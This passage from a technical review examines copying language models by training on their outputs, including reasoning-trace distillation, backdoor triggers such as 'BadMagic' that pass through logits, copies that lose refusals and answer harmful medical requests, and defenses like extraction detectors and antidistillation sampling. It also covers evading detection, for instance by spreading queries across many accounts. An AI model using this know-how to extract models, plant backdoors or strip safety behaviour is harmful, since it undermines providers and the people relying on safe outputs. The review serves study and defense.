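| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and a second training loss, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. They achieved 94.7% of the improvement, a fairer figure because it excludes what the students could do before training. Llama, the only student from another family, had the largest shortfall in the table, gaining 9.2 points from wrong solutions compared with 11.7 from right ones.

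The pattern held outside math. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.4% on tests of general knowledge, science and programming before training, 37.3% after training on correct math solutions, and 38.9% after training on incorrect ones.

One of the paper's examples helps explain this. The problem asks for the product

8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 · … · 2008/2004

in which each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2008/4 = 502. A wrong solution simplified each fraction to (k + 1)/k and noticed the cancellation, but started counting at k = 2 instead of k = 1 and got 503/2. A student that learns from this solution sees a sound method with one slip in it.

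Most of the wrong solutions may be like this, since Qwen3-4B is fairly good at math. Yu and colleagues accept that their result mainly concerns local mistakes. Training on solutions that ramble or contradict themselves might help much less.

### Few problems are enough

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of problems while keeping the number of attempted solutions at about 64,000. The teacher attempted 500 problems 128 times each in one case and 16,000 problems 4 times each in another. They trained the students only on the correct solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% in both cases, and each of the other three students' averages changed by at most 1.2 points.

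This means an attacker may not need to know much about what the target's customers ask. The attacker could copy the target's general way of working through a problem from a much narrower set of prompts, but would still need prompts that bring out its special rules. The number of queries doesn't fall, because 500 problems with 128 attempts each still require 64,000 answers.

The problems don't have to be difficult for the student. Yu and colleagues gave two larger base models about 17,000 problems, with eight tries at each, and kept the problems each model solved at least seven times. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on the teacher's solutions to these problems improved the students' scores on other tests nearly as much as training on 3,000 random ones. Learning the answers to these problems can't explain much of the gain, since the students could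 already solve them.

Changing the subject of the training questions also had little effect. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 44.6% on the math tests after training on science questions, slightly more than after training on math.

These results seem to conflict with the careful choice of problems for s1 and LIMO. Ye and colleagues found that a student trained on solutions to 500 past AIME problems scored about 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on solutions to 500 easy problems. However, R1 wrote those solutions, and it reasons longer on hard problems. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode switched off, and its solutions averaged about 1,300 tokens. A problem's difficulty may matter mostly because it affects the kind of trace the teacher writes.

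### A base model taught by its own descendant

The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, is a public base model, and Alibaba fine-tuned the teacher, Qwen3-4B, from it. The setup therefore resembles copying a secretly customized model by training the base it was built on. Alibaba publishes both models' weights, but the student learned only from text.

Yu and colleagues don't give the teacher's scores on the five math tests. The two models can still be compared on the 3,000 training problems, assuming that the student's test covered all of them:

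| Model | Accuracy on the training problems | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, untrained | 13.1% | 0% |
| Trained on wrong solutions | 34.6% | 65% |
| Trained on right solutions | 36.4% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, the teacher | 46.3% | 100% |

Memorization probably did not inflate the 65% scored by the student trained only on wrong solutions. The student was tested on its own training problems, which would normally raise its score, but the answers it could have memorized were wrong.

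The student may not have become especially similar to Qwen3-4B, however. Yu and colleagues measured correctness, not how often the two models give the same answer. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on correct solutions from Google's Gemma3-12B-it instead, it averaged 38.5% on the math tests, so a teacher from another family produced about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining 4.3 points could come from the base that Qwen3-4B and the student share, but Gemma's solutions may also have been less useful for other reasons.

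A base model is easy to improve because it doesn't yet answer questions consistently. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 tries, but only 19.1% on an average try. After training on correct solutions, those figures rose to 69.6% and 42.8%. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the base could already solve occasionally.

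### What the traces add

Yu and colleagues propose that traces mainly teach a model to organize knowledge it already has, by breaking up a problem and following each step through. They call this the behavioral hypothesis. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason during pre-training and that their examples "just" activate this ability. Ye and colleagues make the same argument and add that the model needs enough room to write out long calculations.

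Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models of the same size and design on the LIMO examples. The older Qwen1.5 then scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, and the newer Qwen2.5 scored 57.1%. Qwen2.5 had better pre-training data, especially for math and code. They don't report Qwen1.5's score before this training, so the comparison shows that the base model limits the result, but not how much each model gained.

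They also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades according to how well the steps were organized, explained and checked. Students trained on the best grade beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024. This is consistent with the finding that wrong answers do little harm, because a well-organized solution can still contain a mistake.

Reasoning for longer helps, even without further training. When s1 produced the marker that ends its trace, Muennighoff and colleagues could replace it with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it reread the word and counted three. Repeating the replacement raised s1's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

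But longer answers can't explain the main results of Yu and colleagues. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy more than doubled after training, while its average answer grew only from 1,382 tokens to 1,497.

Longer traces produced much longer answers. When the teacher used its thinking mode, its traces averaged 9,062 tokens, and the student trained on them wrote about 12,200 tokens per answer. That student's average score was only 2.8 points higher than that of the student trained on short solutions. The gain was concentrated on hard problems. The long-trace student scored 24.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the short-solution student, but 71.9% on the easier MATH test, compared with 76.4%. The 14-billion-parameter student gained 8.6 points on average from the long traces, while the smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse with them than with the short ones.

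A comparison of two training losses suggests that long traces also teach something new. If p is the probability the student gives to the next token in the trace, ordinary fine-tuning minimizes −log p, and the alternative minimizes −p. Their derivatives with respect to p are

−1/p  and  −1

For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning is 100 times as large as the gradient from the alternative. The alternative therefore mostly reinforces what the student was already likely to write.

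When trained on short worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public dataset, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 37.4% with the alternative and 22.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. A base model can apparently improve a great deal just by assigning higher probability to outputs it already tends to produce.

With the long traces, the alternative loss did worse, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.0% instead of 46.4%. That student wrote more than 29,000 tokens per answer and seemed not to have learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues explain that long reasoning depends on moves a base model rarely makes, such as abandoning one approach for another, and that a student trained with the alternative loss barely learns them.

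### Whether more traces keep helping

If a thousand traces only bring out an ability the base model already has, more traces should add little. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,029 traces gave about the same result as training on their 1,000. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the larger set scored 53.3% and the model trained on the smaller set scored 50.0%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the larger set, so the extra traces could still have a large benefit.

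*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) had R1 answer more questions, drawn from many fields, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random samples of different sizes. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Traces | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
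| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |

The first 1,000 of R1's 500,000 traces gave the student model between 38% and 63% of its total improvement, depending on the test. These early traces were far more valuable on average than the later ones, but the remaining 499,000 still accounted for 37% to 62% of the improvement.

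A stronger student gained less from additional traces. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, going from 1,000 traces to 100,000 added 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond, 2.2 on MATH500, 0.9 on MMLU-Pro and 4.6 on SuperGPQA. This fits the idea that traces draw out abilities the base model already has. It also helps explain why s1 and LIMO, which used a 32-billion-parameter model with strong math training, did so well with so few examples.

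Careful selection was less important here than in *s1*. Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on the s1 questions with R1's traces, and it scored 36.9% on GPQA Diamond and 59.4% on MATH500. When they trained it on a random 1,000 of their own examples instead, it scored 37.1% and 57.8%.

The subject of the questions did matter for math. Ten thousand examples from another public collection, OpenThoughts3, brought the Llama student to 72.3% on MATH500, the same score as 500,000 random examples from NaturalThoughts. Li and colleagues point out that most NaturalThoughts questions don't resemble the problems in math tests. So an attacker interested in one field would still do better with questions from that field, though questions on other subjects also help somewhat.

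### Problems the base may have seen

Some of these gains might come from the base model having already seen the test problems or similar ones. The student could then appear to have learned to reason when fine-tuning had only helped it recall a solution. Muennighoff and colleagues removed test questions from their fine-tuning data, but this doesn't rule out recall, because the questions could also be in the pre-training data.

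Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, suspected that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been optimized for MATH500. The model scored 71.2% with no further training and dropped to 61.0% after fine-tuning on another model's final answers.

Newer exams are a better guide because Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before the 2025 AIME. The original s1 scored 50.0% on the 2024 exam but only 26.7% on the 2025 one, a drop that looks suspicious. LIMO scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam. But s1.1, a second version that Muennighoff and colleagues made by having R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions, scored 56.7% on the 2024 exam and 50.0% on the 2025 one. Both versions started from the same Qwen model, so the difference on the 2025 exam must come from the traces. The student evidently learned less from Gemini's traces that it could use on unfamiliar problems.

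R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on 800,000 examples, scored 49.6% on the 2025 exam. On this one test, training on 1,000 traces from R1 therefore worked as well as training on 800 times as many examples. The exam is too short to show that the two models are equally capable in general.

Yu and colleagues tested their four student models on the 2026 AIME, which was too recent for any of them to have seen. The average score rose from 1.3% to 5.5% after training on right solutions and to 5.6% after training on wrong ones. On the 2024 exam, it had risen from 2.9% to 8.0% with either kind. The improvement was only slightly smaller on the new problems, so memorized answers can't account for most of it. These small models were still poor at competition math.

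Similar problems in the base's earlier training may still have helped. If the base was trained on thousands of counting problems, the traces may teach it to apply the right method more reliably. That would be a real gain in ability, but it might not extend to a field that was rare in the base's training. These experiments mainly tested math, science and programming, which public models have been trained on heavily.

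### Reasoning or its surface

A student might also learn to write long traces without learning what makes them useful. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first idiom in the title describes someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan and forgets his own walk.

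The researchers gave the models arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems that people had also been timed solving. R1 wrote longer traces on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for its students, against 0.53 for the chat models they were compared with, so the students seem to have become worse at matching trace length to difficulty.

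The students also became more accurate, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7% for the chat models. They improved most on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%, but not on calculations, which the chat models already did almost perfectly. A purely superficial change wouldn't have improved the answers, although Hu and colleagues call the result superficial imitation. The finding is more about how closely the students copied R1, since they learned to solve more problems without learning when R1 does more reasoning.

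The paper also argues that training lengthens a student's answers by a fixed factor, whatever the problem. Its evidence compares the average cost per correct answer across six pairs of models. These averages can't show whether a given model's answers to easy and hard problems grew by the same factor.

In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) edited traces from R1 and from QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, to see which parts a student needs. Removing repeated attempts at the same approach helped. It raised the AIME 2024 score of a Qwen student trained on QwQ's traces from 33.3% to 40.0%, and removing the most repetition generally worked best. But removing failed approaches as well made results slightly worse, perhaps because seeing an approach fail teaches the student to try another. The loss was greater on harder tests.

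The student's model family also mattered. With traces from QwQ, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from about 80% to 85.3% on MATH500, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fell from 68.0% to 65.3%. The Llama student wrote more than three times as many tokens per answer, which suggests it had learned to keep going without making progress. With the repeated attempts removed, its score rose to 69.7% and its answers became much shorter. Qwen models have strong math training and are also related to QwQ, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

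These results can be reconciled with the 2023 finding that imitation copies mainly style, because a reasoning trace has a style too, with short steps, frequent checks and changes of approach. Writing out an intermediate result makes a correct answer more likely, since the model can use it to work out the next step, whereas ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy lists had no such benefit. A model that copies the style of a trace therefore also copies a way of working. For example, a copy of the insurance model could learn to check the date of the policy before reading the exclusions.

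The base models had also improved, and Qwen2.5 had much more hidden ability to draw out than the LLaMA models of 2023.

### When the target hides its traces

Li and colleagues measured what a student loses when it sees only the final answers. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers with and without the traces and tested it on GPQA Diamond:

| Training data | Accuracy | Average length of the student's answers |
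|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | |
| Final answers only | 34.0% | 321 tokens |
| Traces and final answers | 37.6% | 8,741 tokens |

Without the traces, the student still got 5.0 of the 8.6 points, and its answers were about 27 times shorter. R1's final answers probably contained some explanation, which would have helped. The student couldn't make use of extra thinking time, and its accuracy fell to 32.4% when the researchers told it to think carefully. Leaving out the traces might hurt more on long math problems, where a short answer omits more of the work.

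Hiding the traces reduces how much a model learns from each answer but doesn't prevent reasoning ability from transferring, as Zhang and colleagues found with both an open and a commercial target.

For a company that customizes a public model, the benefit of hiding traces depends partly on the base. The students in these experiments were raw bases or ordinary chat models, so they had to learn to reason at length before answering. If the company starts from a model that already has a thinking mode, such as Qwen3-4B, a copyist can get that ability by downloading the same base. Hiding the traces then protects only what the company's own training changed, such as the order in which its model checks a claim. None of these papers tested how many traces are needed to copy such a change.

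## Refusals and rare behavior that the copy loses

The insurance model's way of checking a claim shows in every letter it writes, so a copy can learn it from ordinary claims. Suppose the owner also trained the model to refuse when an adjuster asks for a letter that gives a false reason for denying a claim. An attacker who sends only routine claim notes never triggers this refusal, so no training method can recover the rule from the answers they collect.

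A hidden behavior sometimes changes the target's output probabilities slightly, but the change usually doesn't show up in sampled text. Suppose certain words in a prompt raise the chance of a refusal from almost nothing to 1 in 1,000, and 150 of the attacker's prompts contain those words. The chance that none of the 150 answers is a refusal is 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 86%. An attacker who can read the logits would see the raised probability on all 150 prompts.

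### A backdoor that passes through logits but not text

Mansurov and colleagues compared text and logits using a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained the trigger, however harmless. Each teacher learned from about 1,000 instructions, half with the trigger and a fixed refusal sentence, and half with neither. One trigger was the nonsense word "BadMagic", two were five-digit numbers, and the fourth was a set of three common words ("name", "difference" and "many") scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused 98.5 to 100% of requests that contained the trigger.

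The teachers started from two public models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. Each had one student that started from the same model and one that started from a smaller model in the same family. The students trained on 3,000 number lists or 3,000 answers to general questions from Dolly, a public dataset, using either the sampled text or the teacher's logits. The table shows how often they refused when a prompt contained the three common words.

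| Student | Untrained | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Logits, numbers | Logits, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same base) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (smaller) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B (same base) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B (smaller) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Across all four triggers, students that learned from text refused 1.7% of the time on average, slightly less than the untrained models (2.2%). Students that learned from logits averaged 20.5%. Most conditions had only one training run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

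The three-word trigger follows a design from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025). The words rarely occur together, so the teacher behaves normally on ordinary prompts. But each word is common by itself and slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities toward the hidden behavior. A student trained on the logits can accumulate these small shifts.

De Muri and colleagues also tested older backdoors with rare triggers, which made a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests. Students that learned from these teachers' logits gave harmful answers to at most 5.7% of triggered requests. With common-word triggers, the rate reached about 60%. It rose as more of the training prompts contained at least one of the words, so even logits reveal little about a trigger if the prompts never come near it. (Mansurov and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence about text, but the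 students learned from logits.)

The two papers' findings on rare triggers conflict. In the newer experiments, the larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of prompts containing "BadMagic" after learning from logits on Dolly, even though ordinary questions don't contain that word. It may have learned to refuse whenever something in a prompt looks out of place. Some students' refusals cited the trigger as the reason, including a refusal to write a database query because "BadMagic" isn't valid SQL. Testing the students on a nonsense word that was not a trigger would show whether this explanation is right.

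Training on text may also have transferred a little of the backdoor. On triggered prompts, the larger Gemma student trained on Dolly text gave each word of the fixed refusal sentence a typical probability of about 25%, up from 4% before training. This wasn't enough to make it refuse. Training on any polite answers might have had the same effect, and the backdoor experiments included no students of a clean teacher for comparison.

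### Benchmark knowledge passes through text

The same study trained other teachers on test questions to see whether knowledge transfers to students more easily than a backdoor does. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four students.

| Test | Untrained | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Logits, numbers | Logits, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
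| ARC-Challenge | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

Text worked as well as logits here, but the gains are small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The largest gain by any student was 6.6 points, or 13 questions. Scores rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and method, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the combinations all share the same questions and only two teachers. A teacher that had not trained on GPQA also raised the smallest Qwen student's score by up to 2.0 points. The GPQA teachers had trained on every question in the test, so anything they passed on may have been memorized answers rather than knowledge of science.

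ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, gives better evidence. The test has 1,172 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the teachers trained on separate questions. The smallest Qwen student scored 57.3% after training on the ARC teacher's Dolly answers and 49.2% after training on a clean teacher's. The Gemma students gained less than a point from the same kind of text, perhaps because they already scored 78% and 89%. Some of the Qwen gain may come from skill at multiple choice, since the teachers learned to answer with a single letter and the test compares the probabilities of the options.

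Training on a benchmark slightly changes a model's probabilities on all sorts of prompts, so its ordinary answers carry some sign of the training, but a backdoor changes almost nothing until the trigger appears.

### A medical copy that answers harmful requests

Ordinary questions also rarely trigger refusals. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied a medical model, Meditron-7B, using only its text outputs. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets, chose 25,000 of the answers at random and used them to train a rank-8 adapter on Llama 3 8B. This took 16 hours on one A100 processor, at an estimated cost of about $12. The questions were all harmless, so the training data included none of Meditron's responses to dangerous ones.

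They then wrote 50 harmful medical requests, on topics such as self-harm and drug misuse, and judged the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Another model reworded seed requests to make 5,000 more.

| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests | Substantive answers, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (target) | 66% | 48.9% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 46% | 47.7% | 78% |
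| Copy | 86% | 65.3% | 94% |

The main weakness of the 50-request test is that it is unclear how well its requests represent real misuse. The 5,000 reworded requests don't help much with this, because they repeat the same themes. Chance is less of a concern. The copy gave 43 unsafe answers and the target gave 33. Their verdicts differed on 10 requests, so the copy must have been the unsafe one all 10 times. If the two models were equally likely to do worse, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

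The two safety measures are also hard to reconcile. Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the requests, yet the classifier marked 66% of its answers unsafe. At least 52% of its answers were therefore marked unsafe without being counted as substantive. Either the classifier's labels depended on the harmful request as well as the answer, or the count of substantive answers missed many.

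The copy also wasn't very close to the target, Meditron, which was built on Llama 2, while the copy was built on Llama 3. On harmless medical questions, the copy's BERTScore similarity to Meditron was 0.416, lower than the untuned Llama 3's 0.495. The copy was most similar to its own base, at 0.541. The paper's discussion gives 0.541 as the similarity between the copy and Meditron, which makes the imitation look better than it was.

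The rise in unsafe answers may have had little to do with Meditron. A model trained on only 1,000 of Meditron's answers from one of the datasets gave unsafe answers to 68% of the requests. If the untuned Llama 3 was the raw version, it had little training in refusing or answering, and training on any questions and answers could have made it answer harmful questions more fully too. A copy trained on harmless medical answers from another source would have tested this, but Jahan and Sun didn't include one.

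### Harmless training also weakens refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the missing control. They took small chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them on Dolly. Some students learned only from the dataset's reference answers, while others also learned from a larger model's logits. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests, so lower is safer.

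| Student and test | Before | Reference answers only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Every student became less safe even when fine-tuned without a teacher. Adding a teacher made little difference to Qwen, or to Gemma on SORRY-Bench, but it made the Llama and Gemma students clearly less safe on HarmBench. Much of the medical copy's loss of safety could therefore come from fine-tuning itself, though the choice of teacher may add to it.

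The damage also depended on formatting. These students trained with the chat template. Without the template's markers, the Gemma student with a teacher reached only 19.2% on SORRY-Bench, but it also improved less at following ordinary instructions. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's template. Their results are less clear, because Gemma scored just 18.3% when the student used the template and the teacher didn't. The large loss appeared only when both used it, as they usually do when a chat model is copied.

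If an attacker starts from the public chat version of a base, the copy begins with that version's refusals and doesn't have to learn them from the target. It may then lose some of them during training, even on ordinary answers.

### When the data contains refusals

The 2023 models that imitated ChatGPT wrote less toxic text when trained on more imitation data, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead models to write offensive text. The training data included conversations with real users, who sometimes make inappropriate requests. Jahan and Sun trained their copy on medical exam questions, which included no such requests.

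Refusals in the data are probably the main reason the two results point in opposite directions, but plain LLaMA had also never been trained to refuse, so imitation couldn't remove that behavior. In addition, the 2023 test measured offensive language, which a model can avoid while giving dangerous medical advice.

A copy can become less safe even when its training data includes refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three chat models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. The answers were to about 28,000 prompts, in ten languages, designed to draw unsafe responses. On a separate set of harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama 3 8B showed no significant change.

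Only 57% of o1-mini's answers were simple refusals. Another 33% engaged carefully with a sensitive topic, such as controversial history, without saying anything harmful. The students may have learned to engage without learning where o1-mini stopped. When the researchers removed these borderline answers from the training data, two of the three students became safer than before training.

A student seems especially likely to lose limits that its teacher follows without stating. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. Stating the limits helps but may not be enough. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a safety gap between teachers and students remained even when the students were trained on the teachers' reasoning about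 safety.

### Tendencies that pass through correct answers

A copy can also inherit an attitude to harm from data with no harmful requests or refusals in it. Tang and Yen trained students from three model families on the correct science and math answers of three Qwen teachers: one harm-accepting, one plain and one harm-avoiding. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

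| Student | Untrained | Harm-accepting teacher | Plain teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Every row has the same order, and the difference between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers persisted when the researchers retrained the Qwen and Granite students with other random seeds. The effect resembles subliminal learning, but here it crossed model families through text. It wasn't universal, since with a Mistral teacher the corresponding Granite students scored 30.3% and 30.7%.

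Much of the signal is in a few word choices. At about 2% of positions, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have produced different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, the difference between the Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't eliminate the difference.

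This tendency passes through text when a refusal backdoor doesn't, probably because the tendency is always active. A model that weighs risks differently may also word thousands of answers to chemistry questions slightly differently, whereas a backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears.

On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the students showed no consistent difference by teacher. But the teachers hardly differed in their tendency to refuse, so these results don't rule out that a student can learn that tendency from ordinary answers. On HarmBench, harmful requests succeeded 5.5% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 5.0% with the harm-avoiding one.

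### Relying on a copy

Someone who deploys a copy can't infer what it will refuse from its test scores or the target's reputation. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of students usually check whether they kept the teacher's skills, not whether they kept its safety behavior, so refusals need a separate test. If a copy handles n independent harmful requests without a failure, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 requests, that bound is about 1%. The test doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to include, such as the insurance model's rule about false reasons.

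Training a copy further to repair it can make it more harmful. Tang and Yen fine-tuned a Qwen student of the plain teacher on answers from a public safety dataset, and its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 21% to 60%. Direct preference optimization, the training method in SODA, lowered the rate to 7% using the same prompts. The method also made students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but they still avoided harm less often than the plain teacher's students (39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen).

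Researchers who study a copy because they can't access the target may draw the wrong conclusions about the target's safety. Unsafe answers from the copy may come from the copying, as they probably did in part with the medical model, so they are weak evidence that the target would give them. Safe answers can mislead too. In the backdoor experiments, every teacher refused almost every triggered prompt, but anyone who tested only the students trained on text would have concluded that there was no backdoor.

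## Making outputs harder to copy and spotting large-scale collection

A company that sells access to a fine-tuned model can defend it by checking incoming prompts for signs that someone is collecting training data, and by changing the model's answers so that a copy learns less from them. Liu and colleagues tested three methods of each kind, with 1,000 queries per attack.

### Telling collection from ordinary use

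The three detectors, PRADA, SEAT and MMD, analyze only the prompts. In the benchmark, a small language model first turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA in 2019 for classifiers. It measures how far each new input is from the nearest earlier one. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but many early attacks made new inputs by altering old ones in regular steps, which distorts the curve. SEAT, from 2021, checks whether a customer's prompts contain an unusual number of very similar pairs.

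MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, compares a batch of prompts with traffic the provider knows to be ordinary. Let k measure the similarity of two embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. If u and u′ come from ordinary traffic, and v and v′ from the batch under test, then

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v)

Suppose pairs of ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.3. If the batch is also ordinary, all three averages are 0.3 and the result is zero. If the batch's prompts resemble each other (0.6) more than they resemble ordinary traffic (0.2), the result is 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

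Liu and colleagues grouped the prompts into batches of 50. They used 16 ordinary batches to set each detector's threshold, aiming for a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary batches. They then tested the detectors on four more ordinary batches and on 20 batches from each of two attacks, plain fine-tuning and QEDKS. Plain fine-tuning used prompts from the shared pool, most of them real chat requests, while QEDKS built nearly all of its prompts from templates and follow-up questions.

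| Detector | Plain fine-tuning, batches caught | QEDKS, batches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT detected every QEDKS batch, so a provider could in principle have stopped that attack after 50 prompts. They almost never detected the prompts from the pool. PRADA did no better on either attack than flagging batches at random.

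Four ordinary batches are far too few to measure the false alarm rate. A detector that flagged half of all ordinary batches would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four. Even at the intended rate of 5%, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts (20 batches) has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the batches are independent. If one batch in 1,000 comes from someone collecting training data, a detector that catches all of these would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one at the same rate, so a provider would need other evidence before closing an account.

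Detection is probably even harder for a specialized product. Adjusters who use the insurance model all day send thousands of prompts on one subject in much the same format, so legitimate use already looks repetitive. A copyist also learns most from prompts that resemble real claims, and the closer the resemblance, the harder the copying is to detect from the prompts alone. In practice, avoiding detection may conflict somewhat with making an accurate copy, since QEDKS produced the most accurate copy in this part of the benchmark but was also the easiest attack to detect.

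The usual detectors also assess each account separately. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, point out that this fails against someone who controls hundreds of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. The provider then has to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or coordinated timing, which none of the three detectors checks for.

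### Changing the answers

Antidistillation sampling, or ADS, changes which words the target chooses. The provider needs a proxy, a model that stands in for the unknown copy, and a task it wants to protect. Write θ for the proxy's weights and ℓ for its loss on that task. A copy that trains on a word v moves its weights in the direction ∇log p_proxy(v), which changes its loss on the task in proportion to

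∇ℓ · ∇log p_proxy(v)

If this number is positive, training on v makes the copy worse at the task. Calculating a gradient for every possible word would be too slow, but the same number is the rate at which log p_proxy(v) changes when the weights move in the direction ∇ℓ. The provider can therefore estimate it by running the proxy twice, once with its normal weights and once with weights shifted by a small step ε:

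h(v) = [ log p_proxy(v; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p_proxy(v; θ) ] / ε

The target then draws each word with a probability proportional to

p_target(v)^(1/τ) × exp( λ h(v) )

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the target would write "because" 60% of the time and "since" 40%, with τ = 1. If λh is 0 for "because" and 1 for "since", the target now writes "since" 64% of the time. A customer wouldn't mind that change, but the same formula can also favor a wrong word over a right one if λ is large enough.

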